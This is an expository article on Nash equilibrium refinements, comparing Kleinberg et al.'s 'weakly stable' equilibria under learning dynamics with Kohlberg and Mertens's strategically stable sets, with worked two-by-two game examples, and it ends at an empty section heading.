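# Weakly Stable Nash Equilibria and Stability Under Perturbation

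## What it means for an equilibrium to survive a perturbation

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by switching alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may randomize. Many games have several, and some of these look fragile because a small chance that an opponent makes a mistake, or a small change in the payoffs, can remove every reason to play them. Since the 1960s, game theorists have proposed a series of tests to identify the equilibria that survive such disturbances.

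Two of these tests have similar names but involve different disturbances, and an equilibrium can pass either test and fail the other. In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens used the word "stable" for sets of equilibria that persist when the players' strategies or payoffs change slightly. In *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) studied players who adjust their play step by step from experience. They used "weakly stable" for a class of equilibria that contains the equilibria where such players end up.

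### Equilibrium and indifference

A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies. A mixed strategy for player $i$ gives each pure strategy $\gamma$ a probability $p_{i\gamma}$, and its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. The payoff from a mixed strategy is an expected payoff, so payoffs must be measured on a suitable scale. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, credit that scale to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who showed that if a player's preferences over lotteries are consistent enough, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the player always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number.

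Write $u_{i\gamma}(p)$ for what player $i$ expects from $\gamma$ while everyone else plays according to the profile $p$. A best reply is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the others' play, and in a Nash equilibrium everyone plays a best reply at once. In terms of supports, $p$ is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and pure strategies $\gamma$ and $\delta$ of that player,

$$p_{i\gamma}>0 \;\Longrightarrow\; u_{i\gamma}(p)\ \ge\ u_{i\delta}(p).$$

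Nash's theorem comes from a fixed-point argument. The best-reply correspondence maps each profile to the set of all profiles in which every player best-replies to it. A profile that belongs to its own set is an equilibrium, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one exists.

If a player's support in equilibrium contains two pure strategies, both must earn the same payoff, because otherwise the player would move all the probability to the better one. A player who randomizes in equilibrium is therefore indifferent, and has no reason to mix in the equilibrium proportions rather than in any others. Those proportions keep the opponents indifferent. In a strict equilibrium, every player would lose by any deviation, which rules out such ties, so every strict equilibrium is pure.

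Many theorists have found this troubling. Hillas and Kohlberg mention the argument that mixed strategies are less stable than pure ones, and they grant that this is true in "a precise sense". But which equilibria look unstable depends a good deal on what one perturbs.

### Three two-by-two games

Three small games show the differences. In each, the row player chooses T or B, the column player chooses L or R, and the row player's payoff is listed first. Let $x$ be the probability of T and $y$ the probability of L.

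In the coordination game both players earn 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The row player expects $2y+(1-y)=1+y$ from T and $y+2(1-y)=2-y$ from B, so T is better when $y>\tfrac12$ and B is better when $y<\tfrac12$. The column player's problem is the same with $x$ in place of $y$. The game therefore has two strict equilibria, (T,L) and (B,R), and a mixed one at $x=y=\tfrac12$. Each player expects 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium, which is less than in either pure equilibrium.

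In matching pennies the row player wins a point from the column player on the diagonal and loses a point off it.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| B | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Whatever pure strategies the players settle on, one of them wants to switch. The only equilibrium is $x=y=\tfrac12$, where each expects 0.

The last table might be called the one-prize game, since only one cell pays anything.

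| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Here (T,L) is a strict equilibrium. (B,R) is also an equilibrium, though a poor one. If the column player is certain to choose R, the row player gets 0 either way, so B is a best response. There are no other equilibria, because any positive $y$ makes T strictly better than B, and once the row player chooses T, the column player prefers L.

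B and R are both weakly dominated, meaning that each has an alternative that does at least as well against everything the opponent can do and strictly better against something. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss admissibility, the principle that rational players never choose such strategies, which would rule out (B,R). The definition of Nash equilibrium allows them because it compares payoffs only at the opponents' actual play, where B and T tie.

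### Disturbing strategies, payoffs and starting points

One way to break that tie is to disturb the strategies. Suppose each player must play every pure strategy with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$, as if the hand occasionally trembled. In the one-prize game, the column player now chooses L at least $\varepsilon$ of the time. T therefore earns at least $\varepsilon$ while B still earns nothing, and the row player moves as much probability to T as the constraint allows, so no equilibrium remains near (B,R). The strict equilibria of the coordination game move only slightly; (T,L), for example, shifts to $x=y=1-\varepsilon$. The two mixed equilibria, at one half, do not move, because both players already play every strategy with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

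One can instead change the payoffs and assume that players make no mistakes. Suppose a small $\delta$ is added to both payoffs at (B,R) in the one-prize game. If $\delta$ is positive, (B,R) becomes a strict equilibrium. If $\delta$ is negative, T strictly dominates B, and (B,R) is no longer an equilibrium. (B,R) therefore fails any test that requires an equilibrium to survive every small change in payoffs.

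Mixed equilibria are more robust to perturbation than their reputation suggests. Hillas and Kohlberg work through a relative of matching pennies in which the winner of each cell gets 1 and the loser 0, except that the row player gets 2 for winning at (T,L). The row player still mixes half and half, but the column player now chooses L with probability $y = \tfrac13$, the only value at which T (worth $2y$) and B (worth $1-y$) are equally good for the row player. Changing one player's payoffs shifts the other player's probabilities, and a small change shifts them only slightly.

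Every tremble amounts to a payoff change. If a player who intends T ends up playing B one time in a hundred, the expected payoffs from intending each strategy differ slightly from those in the original table. But trembles produce only some of the nearby tables, so surviving arbitrary small payoff changes is the harder test for a single equilibrium.

John Harsanyi perturbed payoffs in another way in 1973, to defend mixed equilibria. In his model, each player's payoffs include a small random component that only that player observes. As Hillas and Kohlberg recount, each player then has, with probability 1, a single best reply and plays it. The opponents, who cannot see the random component, face what looks like a mixed strategy. Harsanyi showed that pure equilibria of these noisy games approximate every regular equilibrium of the original game. An equilibrium is regular if the equations defining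 it have an invertible Jacobian (the matrix of their partial derivatives), so that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the payoffs. The mixed equilibria of the coordination game and of matching pennies are both regular.

The remaining option is to keep the game fixed and start the players near an equilibrium rather than at it. They then respond to their incentives and either return to the equilibrium or move away from it. Milchtaich (2020), in *Static Stability in Games*, uses the example of a ball to distinguish static from dynamic stability. The direction of the forces alone shows that a ball is stable at the bottom of a pit and unstable on top of a hill. Static stability in games works the same way, with the players' incentives in place of forces. Dynamic stability also depends on a law of motion, a rule for how players change their behaviour in response to incentives, so an equilibrium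 can be stable under one rule and unstable under another.

### Learning rules and two degrees of stability

Much of the literature on learning in games uses the replicator dynamics, a rule by which each strategy's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the player's average. With $\hat u_i$ for player $i$'s average payoff, Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, write it as

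$$\frac{dp_{i\gamma}}{dt}=p_{i\gamma}\,\bigl(u_{i\gamma}-\hat u_i\bigr).$$

Play is at rest when all the strategies in each player's support earn that player the same payoff. Every Nash equilibrium has this property. Panageas and Piliouras point out that other profiles have it too, because an unused strategy stays at probability zero however well it would do. In the coordination game, (T,R) is a rest point, although both players would like to leave it.

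Multiplicative weights is a step-by-step relative of the same rule. The player keeps a weight on each strategy, multiplies it each round by a factor that depends on the strategy's payoff, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In one common version,

$$p_{i\gamma}(t+1)=p_{i\gamma}(t)\,\frac{1+\varepsilon\,u_{i\gamma}}{1+\varepsilon\,\hat u_i},$$

where the small number $\varepsilon$ is now the learning rate. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the path comes to resemble that of the replicator dynamics.

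To test whether a rest point is stable, we approximate the rule near that point by a linear one. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian give the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink. A rest point is linearly stable if no eigenvalue has a positive real part or, for a rule that updates in discrete steps, if no eigenvalue has modulus above 1. Asymptotic stability is a stronger condition, which requires trajectories that start nearby to stay nearby and converge to the point. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which play converges to it.

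In the coordination game the replicator dynamics reduce to

$$\dot x=x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \dot y=y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

At (T,L) and (B,R) both eigenvalues are −1, so each point is asymptotically stable. At the mixed equilibrium the eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. If both players lean slightly toward T and L, each gives the other a reason to lean further, and play moves to (T,L). Play converges to (T,L) from any interior start with $x+y>1$ and to (B,R) from any with $x+y<1$. Only starts exactly on the line $x+y=1$ can lead to the mixed equilibrium, so its basin has zero area. Yet this equilibrium survives trembles, payoff changes and Harsanyi's noise.

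Matching pennies shows how the two degrees of stability differ. Under the replicator dynamics, the eigenvalues at its equilibrium are $+i$ and $-i$, with real part zero, so the equilibrium is linearly stable. But the product $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ stays constant along every path, so the players circle the equilibrium, never approaching it. Under multiplicative weights, a closely related rule, the eigenvalues become $1\pm i\varepsilon$. Their modulus, $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, is slightly above 1, so the equilibrium is unstable and play spirals outward.

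A linearly stable equilibrium can also fail to survive a perturbation. In the one-prize game the replicator equations are $\dot x=x(1-x)y$ and $\dot y=y(1-y)x$. At (B,R) every first-order term vanishes, so both eigenvalues are 0 and the equilibrium counts as linearly stable. But play that starts with some probability on both T and L moves away from (B,R) and ends at (T,L). The eigenvalue test rules out exponentially fast escape but not slower escape.

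### Generic, potential and congestion games

Many theorems about perturbations hold for "almost all" games. A two-by-two table contains eight payoffs, so it can be treated as a point in eight-dimensional space, and larger games as points in larger spaces. A generic game is one outside an exceptional set of measure zero, which means that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in that set. The standard theorem, which goes back to Robert Wilson in 1971 and Harsanyi in 1973, is that almost all finite games are regular, meaning that all their equilibria are regular, and have a finite, odd number of equilibria. The coordination game has three equilibria and matching pennies has one. The one-prize game has two, so it must be exceptional, and nearly any small change to its payoffs leaves it with one or three.

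The learning literature concentrates on potential games, in which a single function $P$ records every player's gain from every unilateral deviation:

$$u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i})=P(s_i',s_{-i})-P(s_i,s_{-i}),$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for the other players' choices. When all players get the same payoff, as in the coordination game and the one-prize game, that common payoff serves as $P$. Matching pennies has no potential. Starting from (T,L), the column player gains 2 by moving to R, the row player then gains 2 by moving to B, and two more profitable moves bring the players back to where they began. A potential would have to rise four times and return to its old value. In a potential game nothing of the kind can happen, and under the replicator dynamics the expected value of $P$ rises until play comes to rest.

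Congestion games are the standard case. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and pays for each resource an amount that depends on how many players use it. If $c_e(k)$ is the cost of resource $e$ with $k$ users and $\ell_e(s)$ is the number of users under the profile $s$, then player $i$ pays

$$c_i(s)=\sum_{e\in s_i}c_e\bigl(\ell_e(s)\bigr).$$

Summing $c_e(1)+\dots+c_e(\ell_e(s))$ over all resources gives a potential, in cost terms, that falls whenever a player lowers their own cost by switching. The coordination game is also a congestion game. Suppose two players each choose one of two machines, and each player's cost is the number of players using their machine. Each has a cost of 2 if they share a machine and 1 if they use different ones. Subtracting these costs from 3 gives payoffs of 1 and 2. If T and R stand for one machine and B and L for the other,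 these payoffs match the table above.

When Kleinberg and colleagues prove a result for "almost all" congestion games, they draw the costs at random, independently for each resource, and keep the game's structure fixed. A theorem about generic games, by contrast, may not apply to any congestion game, because congestion games form a measure-zero set among payoff tables. In a two-machine game, for example, four costs determine all eight payoffs.

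### Two meanings of "stable"

Kohlberg and Mertens's 1986 paper belongs to a line of research that Reinhard Selten opened in 1965, when he showed that some Nash equilibria rest on choices no rational player would carry out. This research aims to find which equilibria are self-enforcing among fully rational players. Among other notions, Kohlberg and Mertens proposed what later authors call a KM-stable set: a minimal closed set of Nash equilibria such that every game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium near the set. Players in this theory do not learn or adjust their play over time. Kohlberg and Mertens distinguish strategic stability from dynamic stability, and Kohlberg kept that distinction ten years later in a survey with Hillas, which is almost exclusively about what they call the "purely rational" approach. Kohlberg and Mertens also introduced hyperstable sets, the counterpart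 for payoff perturbations, in the 1986 paper. In 2025 Pahl and Pimienta proved a two-player case of a long-standing conjecture about these sets.

Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to know which equilibria the multiplicative-weights rule produces in congestion games, which can have many equilibria with very different total costs. They call an equilibrium weakly stable if, whenever one randomizing player switches to any pure strategy in its support, every other player stays indifferent among the strategies in its own support. This definition uses only the game's payoffs, without trembles or changes to the payoff table, and the switch it considers is not small. By a theorem, any equilibrium that meets a certain stability criterion from dynamical systems theory is also weakly stable. The word "stable" comes from that theory, not from the 1986 work on stability. Others use "weakly stable" differently.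 Milchtaich, for example, applies it to profiles from which the average incentive to move, taken over all orders in which the players might switch, is never positive.

The two literatures overlap in potential games. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014) proved in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games* that the set of profiles that maximize the potential contains a strategically stable set of pure equilibria. In the one-prize game, the only maximizer is (T,L), and the replicator dynamics also converge to it from every interior starting point.

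Accounts of stability also differ on games with several strict equilibria. Hillas and Kohlberg consider a game that pays each player 10 at (T,L), 1 at (B,R) and 0 otherwise. They are willing to call (B,R) unintuitive but insist that it is self-enforcing. They treat the choice between the two equilibria as a matter of selection, which they distinguish from refinement, the search for conditions that any reasonable equilibrium must meet. Milchtaich, by contrast, counts only the better equilibrium as stable in a similar game with payoffs of 3 and 1, and notes that Kohlberg and Mertens assign that choice to bargaining before play. A learning rule provides another way to compare strict equilibria, since each has a basin of attraction and the basins can differ in size.

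## Kohlberg and Mertens on strategically stable sets

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing and whether every game has one. A way of playing is self-enforcing if no player who expects the others to follow it has reason to deviate. By the 1980s theorists had proposed several tests stricter than Nash's, most of them meant to repair a fault in an earlier one. Kohlberg and Mertens instead began by listing the conditions a satisfactory definition should meet, then looked for one that met them.

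### The tests that came before

Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he proposed an early test of stability in 1962. They called an equilibrium $p$ essential if for every $\eta>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that any game whose payoffs differ by less than $\delta$ has an equilibrium within $\eta$ of $p$. Regular equilibria are essential because they vary smoothly with the payoffs, but some games have no essential equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg reproduce one such game, which might be called the indifference game, from the 1986 paper.

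| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

T beats M and B whatever the column player does. The column player earns 2 from either L or R against T, so T together with any mixture of L and R is an equilibrium. Adding a tiny bonus to the column player's payoff at either (T,L) or (T,R) makes that outcome the only equilibrium, so no single equilibrium of the original game is close to the equilibria of both perturbed games.

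Reinhard Selten approached the problem through game trees, which record the order of moves and what each player knows when moving. In equilibrium, a strategy can prescribe a foolish choice at a point that play never reaches, because that choice does not affect the player's payoff. In 1965 Selten proposed requiring an equilibrium in every subgame, that is, in every part of the tree that could stand as a game by itself. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) judged this requirement too weak, renamed it subgame perfection, and gave the name "perfect" to a stricter concept based on trembles.

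In a game given by a payoff table, a profile is completely mixed if every pure strategy has positive probability. An equilibrium $p$ is perfect if some sequence of completely mixed profiles $p^1,p^2,\dots$ converges to $p$ and each player's strategy in $p$ is a best reply to every profile in the sequence. Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* that the perfect equilibria of a two-player game are exactly the equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

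The word "some" makes the test lenient, because the analyst may choose whichever trembles support the equilibrium. The next game has the structure of a well-known example in the 1986 paper. The row player can take an outside option, T, worth 2 to each player. If the row player chooses M or B instead, the players face a coordination problem whose better equilibrium is worth 3 to each.

| | L | R |
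|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 3, 3 | $x$, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let $x$ be either 1.5 or 0. In both cases (M,L) is a strict equilibrium, but (T,R) is an equilibrium too, since no strategy pays the row player more than 2 against R. (T,R) is also perfect, because R is the column player's best reply if the row player plays B by mistake much more often than M. Its perfection depends on B, which no row player would choose because T always pays more. Without B, R is weakly dominated and (T,R) is no longer perfect.

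Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, limits which trembles count. The idea is that players take more care to avoid expensive mistakes. A completely mixed profile $p$ is $\varepsilon$-proper if

$$u_{i\gamma}(p)<u_{i\delta}(p)\;\Longrightarrow\;p_{i\gamma}\le\varepsilon\,p_{i\delta},$$

and a proper equilibrium is a limit of $\varepsilon$-proper profiles as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Every finite game has one, and every proper equilibrium is perfect. When $x=1.5$ this removes (T,R). Against R, the mistake M yields 1.5 and the mistake B only 1, so M must be far more likely than B, and the column player should then switch to L. When $x=0$ the ranking of the mistakes reverses, B becomes the likelier one, and (T,R) is proper.

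Okada (1981), in *On stability of perfect equilibrium points*, strengthened Selten's test in a different direction. As Aliprantis and Topolyan (2009) explain in *Continuity and Equilibrium Stability*, a perfect equilibrium is stable against at least one sequence of trembles that shrinks to zero, and a strictly perfect equilibrium is stable against every such sequence. (T,R) fails Okada's test for both values of $x$, and (M,L) passes because it is strict. But the indifference game has no strictly perfect equilibrium, because the column player must choose L if the row player trembles to M more often than to B, and R if the row player trembles to B more often.

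Perfect and proper equilibria always exist, but (T,R) is both perfect and proper, at least when $x=0$. Requiring an equilibrium to be essential or strictly perfect rules out (T,R), but a game may have no such equilibrium.

### Three requirements and a redrawn tree

The abstract of the 1986 paper lists three conditions that seem necessary for an equilibrium to be self-enforcing: backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance. Van Damme reports that Kohlberg and Mertens declined to call their requirements axioms because some of them involve terms from outside decision theory.

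Backward induction requires players to choose sensibly at every point of the game tree, including points that the equilibrium never reaches. David Kreps and Robert Wilson had made this idea precise in 1982 with sequential equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium pairs the players' strategies with beliefs about which position they have reached in each information set, which is a set of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Every choice must be optimal given those beliefs, and the beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when players could make any move by mistake, as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. A solution satisfies backward induction if it contains a sequential equilibrium.

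Iterated dominance means that removing a dominated strategy should not overturn the solution. If everyone knows that a rational player will never use a strategy B, then B should not determine what the others do. The same applies to strategies that become dominated after the first removal. A companion requirement extends the principle to undominated strategies that are never a best reply to anything in the proposed solution.

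Invariance means that the solution should depend only on the reduced normal form, which is the payoff table left after deleting every pure strategy that gives all players the same payoffs as some mixture of the same player's other strategies. On this view, two game trees with the same reduced normal form describe the same strategic problem and should have the same solution.

Invariance is the contested requirement. Selten argued against it that subgame perfection cannot be detected in the payoff table, so the table is an inadequate representation of the game tree. Hillas and Kohlberg reply with an argument that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. A player who had to fix a complete plan in advance could think through every contingency, and each would affect the player's incentives just as if it had arisen during play. So even if the tree's structure matters to the player's reasoning,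 the player can do that reasoning with the table.

The game with the outside option shows the consequences of accepting this. Take $x=1.5$ and suppose first that the row player chooses among T, M and B in a single move. If the row player chooses M or B, the column player then picks L or R without seeing which. The bad equilibrium (T,R) is sequential in this version. The column player does not expect to move, so if they do have to move, they can believe that the row player chose B, and R is the best reply to B.

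We can redraw the tree so that the row player first chooses between T and going on, and chooses between M and B only after going on. This changes nothing of substance, and the payoff table is the same. But the choice between M and B is now a separate decision, and M gives the row player a higher payoff whatever the column player does (3 against 0, or 1.5 against 1). A sequential equilibrium must therefore have the row player choose M there. The column player must believe that the row player chose M, and so replies with L. Going on then gives the row player 3, so the row player gives up the outside option, and the bad equilibrium is no longer sequential.

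With $x=0$ this redrawing is not enough, because B is the better choice against R. But players can already randomize, so invariance also permits adding an explicit lottery to the tree. Let X be the plan "T with probability $\tfrac34$, M with probability $\tfrac14$", and offer it to the row player alongside M and B after the decision to go on.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| M | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
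| X | 2.25, 2.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |

X beats B in both columns, so the row player never plays B. L is then better for the column player against both M and X, and M is the row player's best reply to L. The subgame's only equilibrium is therefore (M, L), which gives each player 3, so continuing to the subgame is better than taking the outside option. Any lottery that puts a weight between $\tfrac12$ and 1 on T has the same effect, as van Damme shows for a closely related game.

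Kohlberg and Mertens also reached this conclusion by a more intuitive argument, which they called forward induction. Suppose the column player expected T but sees the row player continue, giving up a sure payoff of 2. Choosing B would earn the row player at most 1, so continuing makes sense only if the row player plans to choose M, and the column player should answer with L. Iterated dominance gives the same result in the table by deleting B, then R, then T.

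Forward induction can be surprisingly powerful. Van Damme discusses a game in which two players must coordinate on one of two equilibria. The first gives the row player 3 and the column player 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and both get nothing if they fail to coordinate. Before play, the row player may publicly destroy one unit of their own payoff. A row player who did this and then aimed for the second equilibrium would get 0 at best, so the column player should infer that the row player is aiming for the first and play the same equilibrium. Destroying the unit therefore secures the row player 2. But then a row player who does not destroy it must expect more than 2, which only the first equilibrium offers. The row player thus gets their preferred equilibrium by having the option to destroy the unit, without using it.

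How convincing this argument is depends on whether an unexpected move should be read as part of a rational plan for the game as described. Hillas and Kohlberg cite 1988 work by Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine, who allowed such a move to be evidence that the payoffs differ from those in the table. If only the payoffs of the player who made the move may differ, every perfect equilibrium of the table, including (T,R), is self-enforcing. If everyone's payoffs may differ, every Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing. The argument also requires a single person to make both decisions. If one agent chooses between T and going on, and another chooses between M and B, the first agent's move reveals nothing about the second's plans. Selten preferred to represent games in the agent normal form, which assigns a separate agent to each information set.

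### Why no single equilibrium will do

Two small games show that no rule can always select a single equilibrium and still meet the requirements. In one of them, the indifference game, T strictly dominates both B and M, so by iterated dominance the solution should survive the removal of either. If B is removed, L does as well as R against T and better against M, so R is weakly dominated and only (T,L) is admissible. If M is removed instead, L is weakly dominated and only (T,R) is admissible. No single equilibrium is consistent with both removals, but a solution that contains both equilibria is.

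The other game, which Hillas and Kohlberg also take from the 1986 paper, shows a tension between invariance and backward induction. The row player can either take 1 point from the column player and leave, or stay and play matching pennies for 2 points.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| B | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| M | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |

I will call this the exit game. If $y$ is again the probability of L, M gives the row player an expected payoff of $4y-2$ and B gives $2-4y$, so T is a best reply when $y$ lies between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. The equilibria are exactly those in which the row player leaves by choosing T and $y$ is in this range. In the obvious game tree, the row player first decides whether to leave, and if he stays, the players choose simultaneously. Backward induction then selects $y=\tfrac12$, because the subgame after he stays is matching pennies, which has only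 that equilibrium.

Now add a lottery Y that yields T with probability $\alpha$ and M otherwise, and offer it after the decision to stay. The reduced table is unchanged. Y is worth $(2-\alpha)y+(3\alpha-2)(1-y)$ to the row player, and in the only equilibrium of the new subgame the row player mixes Y with B. Setting the two values equal gives

$$y=\frac{4-3\alpha}{8-4\alpha}.$$

The row player still prefers to leave, but backward induction now selects a different $y$ for each $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, $y$ falls from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac14$, and at $\alpha=\tfrac12$ it is $\tfrac5{12}$. A lottery between T and B covers the other half of the range in the same way. All these trees should have the same solution, and that solution should contain the backward-induction equilibrium of each. If the solution is also closed, it must contain every equilibrium of the game.

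Van Damme adds an example in which backward induction conflicts with the removal of strategies that are never a best reply. Two players take turns to either take the money on the table, which ends the game, or pass. Player 1 can take 1 dollar, then player 2 can take 2, then player 1 can take 4, and if player 1 passes a second time, each player gets 3. By backward induction, player 1 takes the first dollar, because player 2 would take the 2 if given the chance. Suppose these plans were the whole solution. Against a player 2 who always takes, "pass, then take 4" earns player 1 nothing, so one should be able to delete it. But after the deletion, player 2 does better by passing, since a player 1 who passes at the start will also pass at the end. Player 1 then passes too, and both get 3. To prevent this, the solution must also contain a strategy against which "pass, then take 4" is a best reply,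 such as the one where player 2 passes with probability $\tfrac14$.

It is less clear what it means for a set to be the solution of a game. Hillas and Kohlberg start from the view that a mixed strategy describes other people's uncertainty about what a player will do. In the exit game the row player needs to know only that $y$ lies between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, so a theory that gives an exact value gives more than any player needs. They concede that their understanding is incomplete, and that games with more than two players cause real trouble, because a third player's best choice could depend on the exact value of $y$. Van Damme offers another justification. What the column player should do after the row player has irrationally stayed depends on the form of the irrationality, and a theory of rational play may reasonably leave that unspecified.

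Kohlberg and Mertens wanted the sets to be connected, so that one can move from any equilibrium to any other without leaving the set. For almost all payoffs on a given game tree, the equilibria in a connected set differ only in what players would do at points that play never reaches, so the set still predicts a single outcome. In their abstract, they also play down the departure from the tradition of single-equilibrium solutions, saying that in generic games the sets shrink to points.

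### Three kinds of stable set

The paper offers three definitions, which differ only in the disturbances they allow. For a given class of disturbances, a closed set $C$ of Nash equilibria is robust if, for every neighbourhood $U$ of $C$, every sufficiently small disturbance in the class leaves the game with an equilibrium in $U$. The solutions are the minimal robust sets, those that contain no smaller robust set. Without this requirement, the set of all equilibria would always qualify, since a slightly disturbed game cannot have equilibria far from all the original ones.

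A hyperstable set is minimal with respect to all small changes in payoffs, both in the game itself and in every equivalent game, meaning every game with the same reduced normal form. One may therefore add any mixed strategy to the payoff table as a pure strategy and then change its payoffs independently of those of the strategies it mixes.

A fully stable set is a minimal set of equilibria that is stable under small restrictions on the players' mixed strategies. Each player's mixed strategies form a simplex, which is a segment for two pure strategies and a triangle for three. A restriction replaces the simplex with a polyhedron that lies in its interior and almost fills it. Since the polyhedron may have many corners, the probability of a particular mistake can depend on which strategy the player intended.

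A stable set, or KM-stable set, is minimal with respect to simple trembles. For each player $i$ there is a small probability $\varepsilon_i>0$ of a mistake and a completely mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ that describes what happens when the mistake occurs. A player who intends $p_i$ in fact plays

$$(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i+\varepsilon_i\,\sigma_i.$$

This perturbation shrinks the simplex slightly without changing its shape. A player's mistakes don't depend on the strategy they intend to play. As in Okada's test, a robust set must withstand every choice of $\sigma_i$, but different equilibria in the set may withstand different trembles.

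The indifference game shows how the stable set depends on the kind of disturbance. When trembles favour M, every equilibrium is near (T,L), and when they favour B, every equilibrium is near (T,R). When M and B are equally likely, there are equilibria near both points. The KM-stable set is therefore {(T,L), (T,R)}. The hyperstable set is larger. If we add the mixture "L with probability $\tfrac13$, R with probability $\tfrac23$" as a third column and give the column player a small bonus for using it against T, the only equilibrium is T with that mixture. The same construction works for every other mixture of L and R, so the hyperstable set is the whole segment between (T,L) and (T,R).

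Kohlberg and Mertens proved that every hyperstable set contains a fully stable set, and every fully stable set contains a KM-stable set, because each class of disturbances includes the next. A shrunken simplex is one of the polyhedra that full stability allows. A player confined to a polyhedron is in effect choosing among its corners, each of which lies close to some mixed strategy of the original game. Listing the corners as pure strategies gives an equivalent form of the game with slightly altered payoffs.

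### The graph of equilibria and the existence proof

It remains to show that such sets exist. Kohlberg and Mertens proved this by looking at all games of a given size together. Fix the players and their pure strategies, let $\Gamma$ be the space of all payoff tables, and let

$$E=\{(G,p): G\in\Gamma,\ p \text{ is a Nash equilibrium of } G\}$$

be the graph of the equilibrium correspondence. Their structure theorem states that $E$ is homeomorphic to $\Gamma$: there is a one-to-one map between the two that is continuous in both directions. However much the graph folds over itself, one can flatten it out into an ordinary space without tearing or gluing.

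The simplest case has one player and two strategies. Let $d$ be the payoff advantage of the first strategy over the second. The player uses the second strategy if $d<0$, the first if $d>0$, and any mixture of the two if $d=0$. The graph of the probability of the first strategy against $d$ is therefore horizontal at 0 for $d<0$, vertical at $d=0$, and horizontal at 1 for $d>0$. It is a line with two corners that can be continuously straightened.

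The general proof straightens the graph by an explicit formula. Split each player's payoff from a pure strategy $\gamma$ into its average over all the opponents' pure choices, $\bar u_{i\gamma}$, and the remaining variation $\tilde u_i$ around that average. Given a game and one of its equilibria $p$, set

$$z_{i\gamma}=p_{i\gamma}+u_{i\gamma}(p),$$

and send the pair $(G,p)$ to the game that keeps the variation $\tilde u$ but has $z$ in place of the averages. No information is lost. To recover the equilibrium, find for each player the one number $v_i$ for which

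$$\sum_\gamma \max(z_{i\gamma}-v_i,\,0)=1.$$

The terms of this sum are the probabilities $p_{i\gamma}$, and the payoffs are $u_{i\gamma}(p)=\min(z_{i\gamma},v_i)$. Every strategy in the support therefore earns exactly $v_i$, and every other strategy earns at most $v_i$, so $p$ is an equilibrium. Once $p$ is known, subtracting the part of the payoff that comes from $\tilde u$ recovers the original averages.

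The second half of the theorem concerns the projection that sends each point $(G,p)$ of the graph to its game $G$. Combined with the straightening map, this projection becomes a map from $\Gamma$ to itself, and one can deform that map continuously into the identity while keeping points far out in the space far out. The graph lies over the space of games like a crumpled sheet on a floor, with several layers above some games. If one counts a layer as $+1$ when it lies the right way up and as $-1$ when a fold has turned it over, the total is therefore always $+1$.

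This count assigns an integer, the index, to each connected component of a game's equilibria. In the coordination game of the previous section, each strict equilibrium has index $+1$ and the mixed one has index $-1$. In the one-prize game, (T,L) has index $+1$, so (B,R) must have index 0, and it lies on the edge of a fold. The small bonus that makes (B,R) strict also creates a mixed equilibrium near it, and their indices cancel.

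The equilibria of a game form finitely many connected components because they are defined by finitely many polynomial inequalities. The indices of the components sum to $+1$, so at least one component has a nonzero index. If some arbitrarily close game had no equilibrium near that component, the sheet would have a hole there and the component's index would be zero. Every game therefore has a component that survives all small changes in payoffs.

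Hyperstability also requires survival in each of the game's infinitely many equivalent forms. If each of the finitely many components failed in some equivalent form, we could choose one such form for each component and build a larger game containing all their strategies. Any disturbance that destroys a component in one form carries over to the larger game if the remaining strategies get the payoffs of the corresponding mixtures. No component of the larger game would then survive all small changes, which contradicts the previous step. So some component is robust in every form. Every robust set contains a minimal one, since the intersection of a shrinking chain of closed robust sets is again robust. Every game therefore has a single component that contains a hyperstable set and, by the nesting, a fully stable set and a KM-stable set.

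### Which requirements the definitions meet

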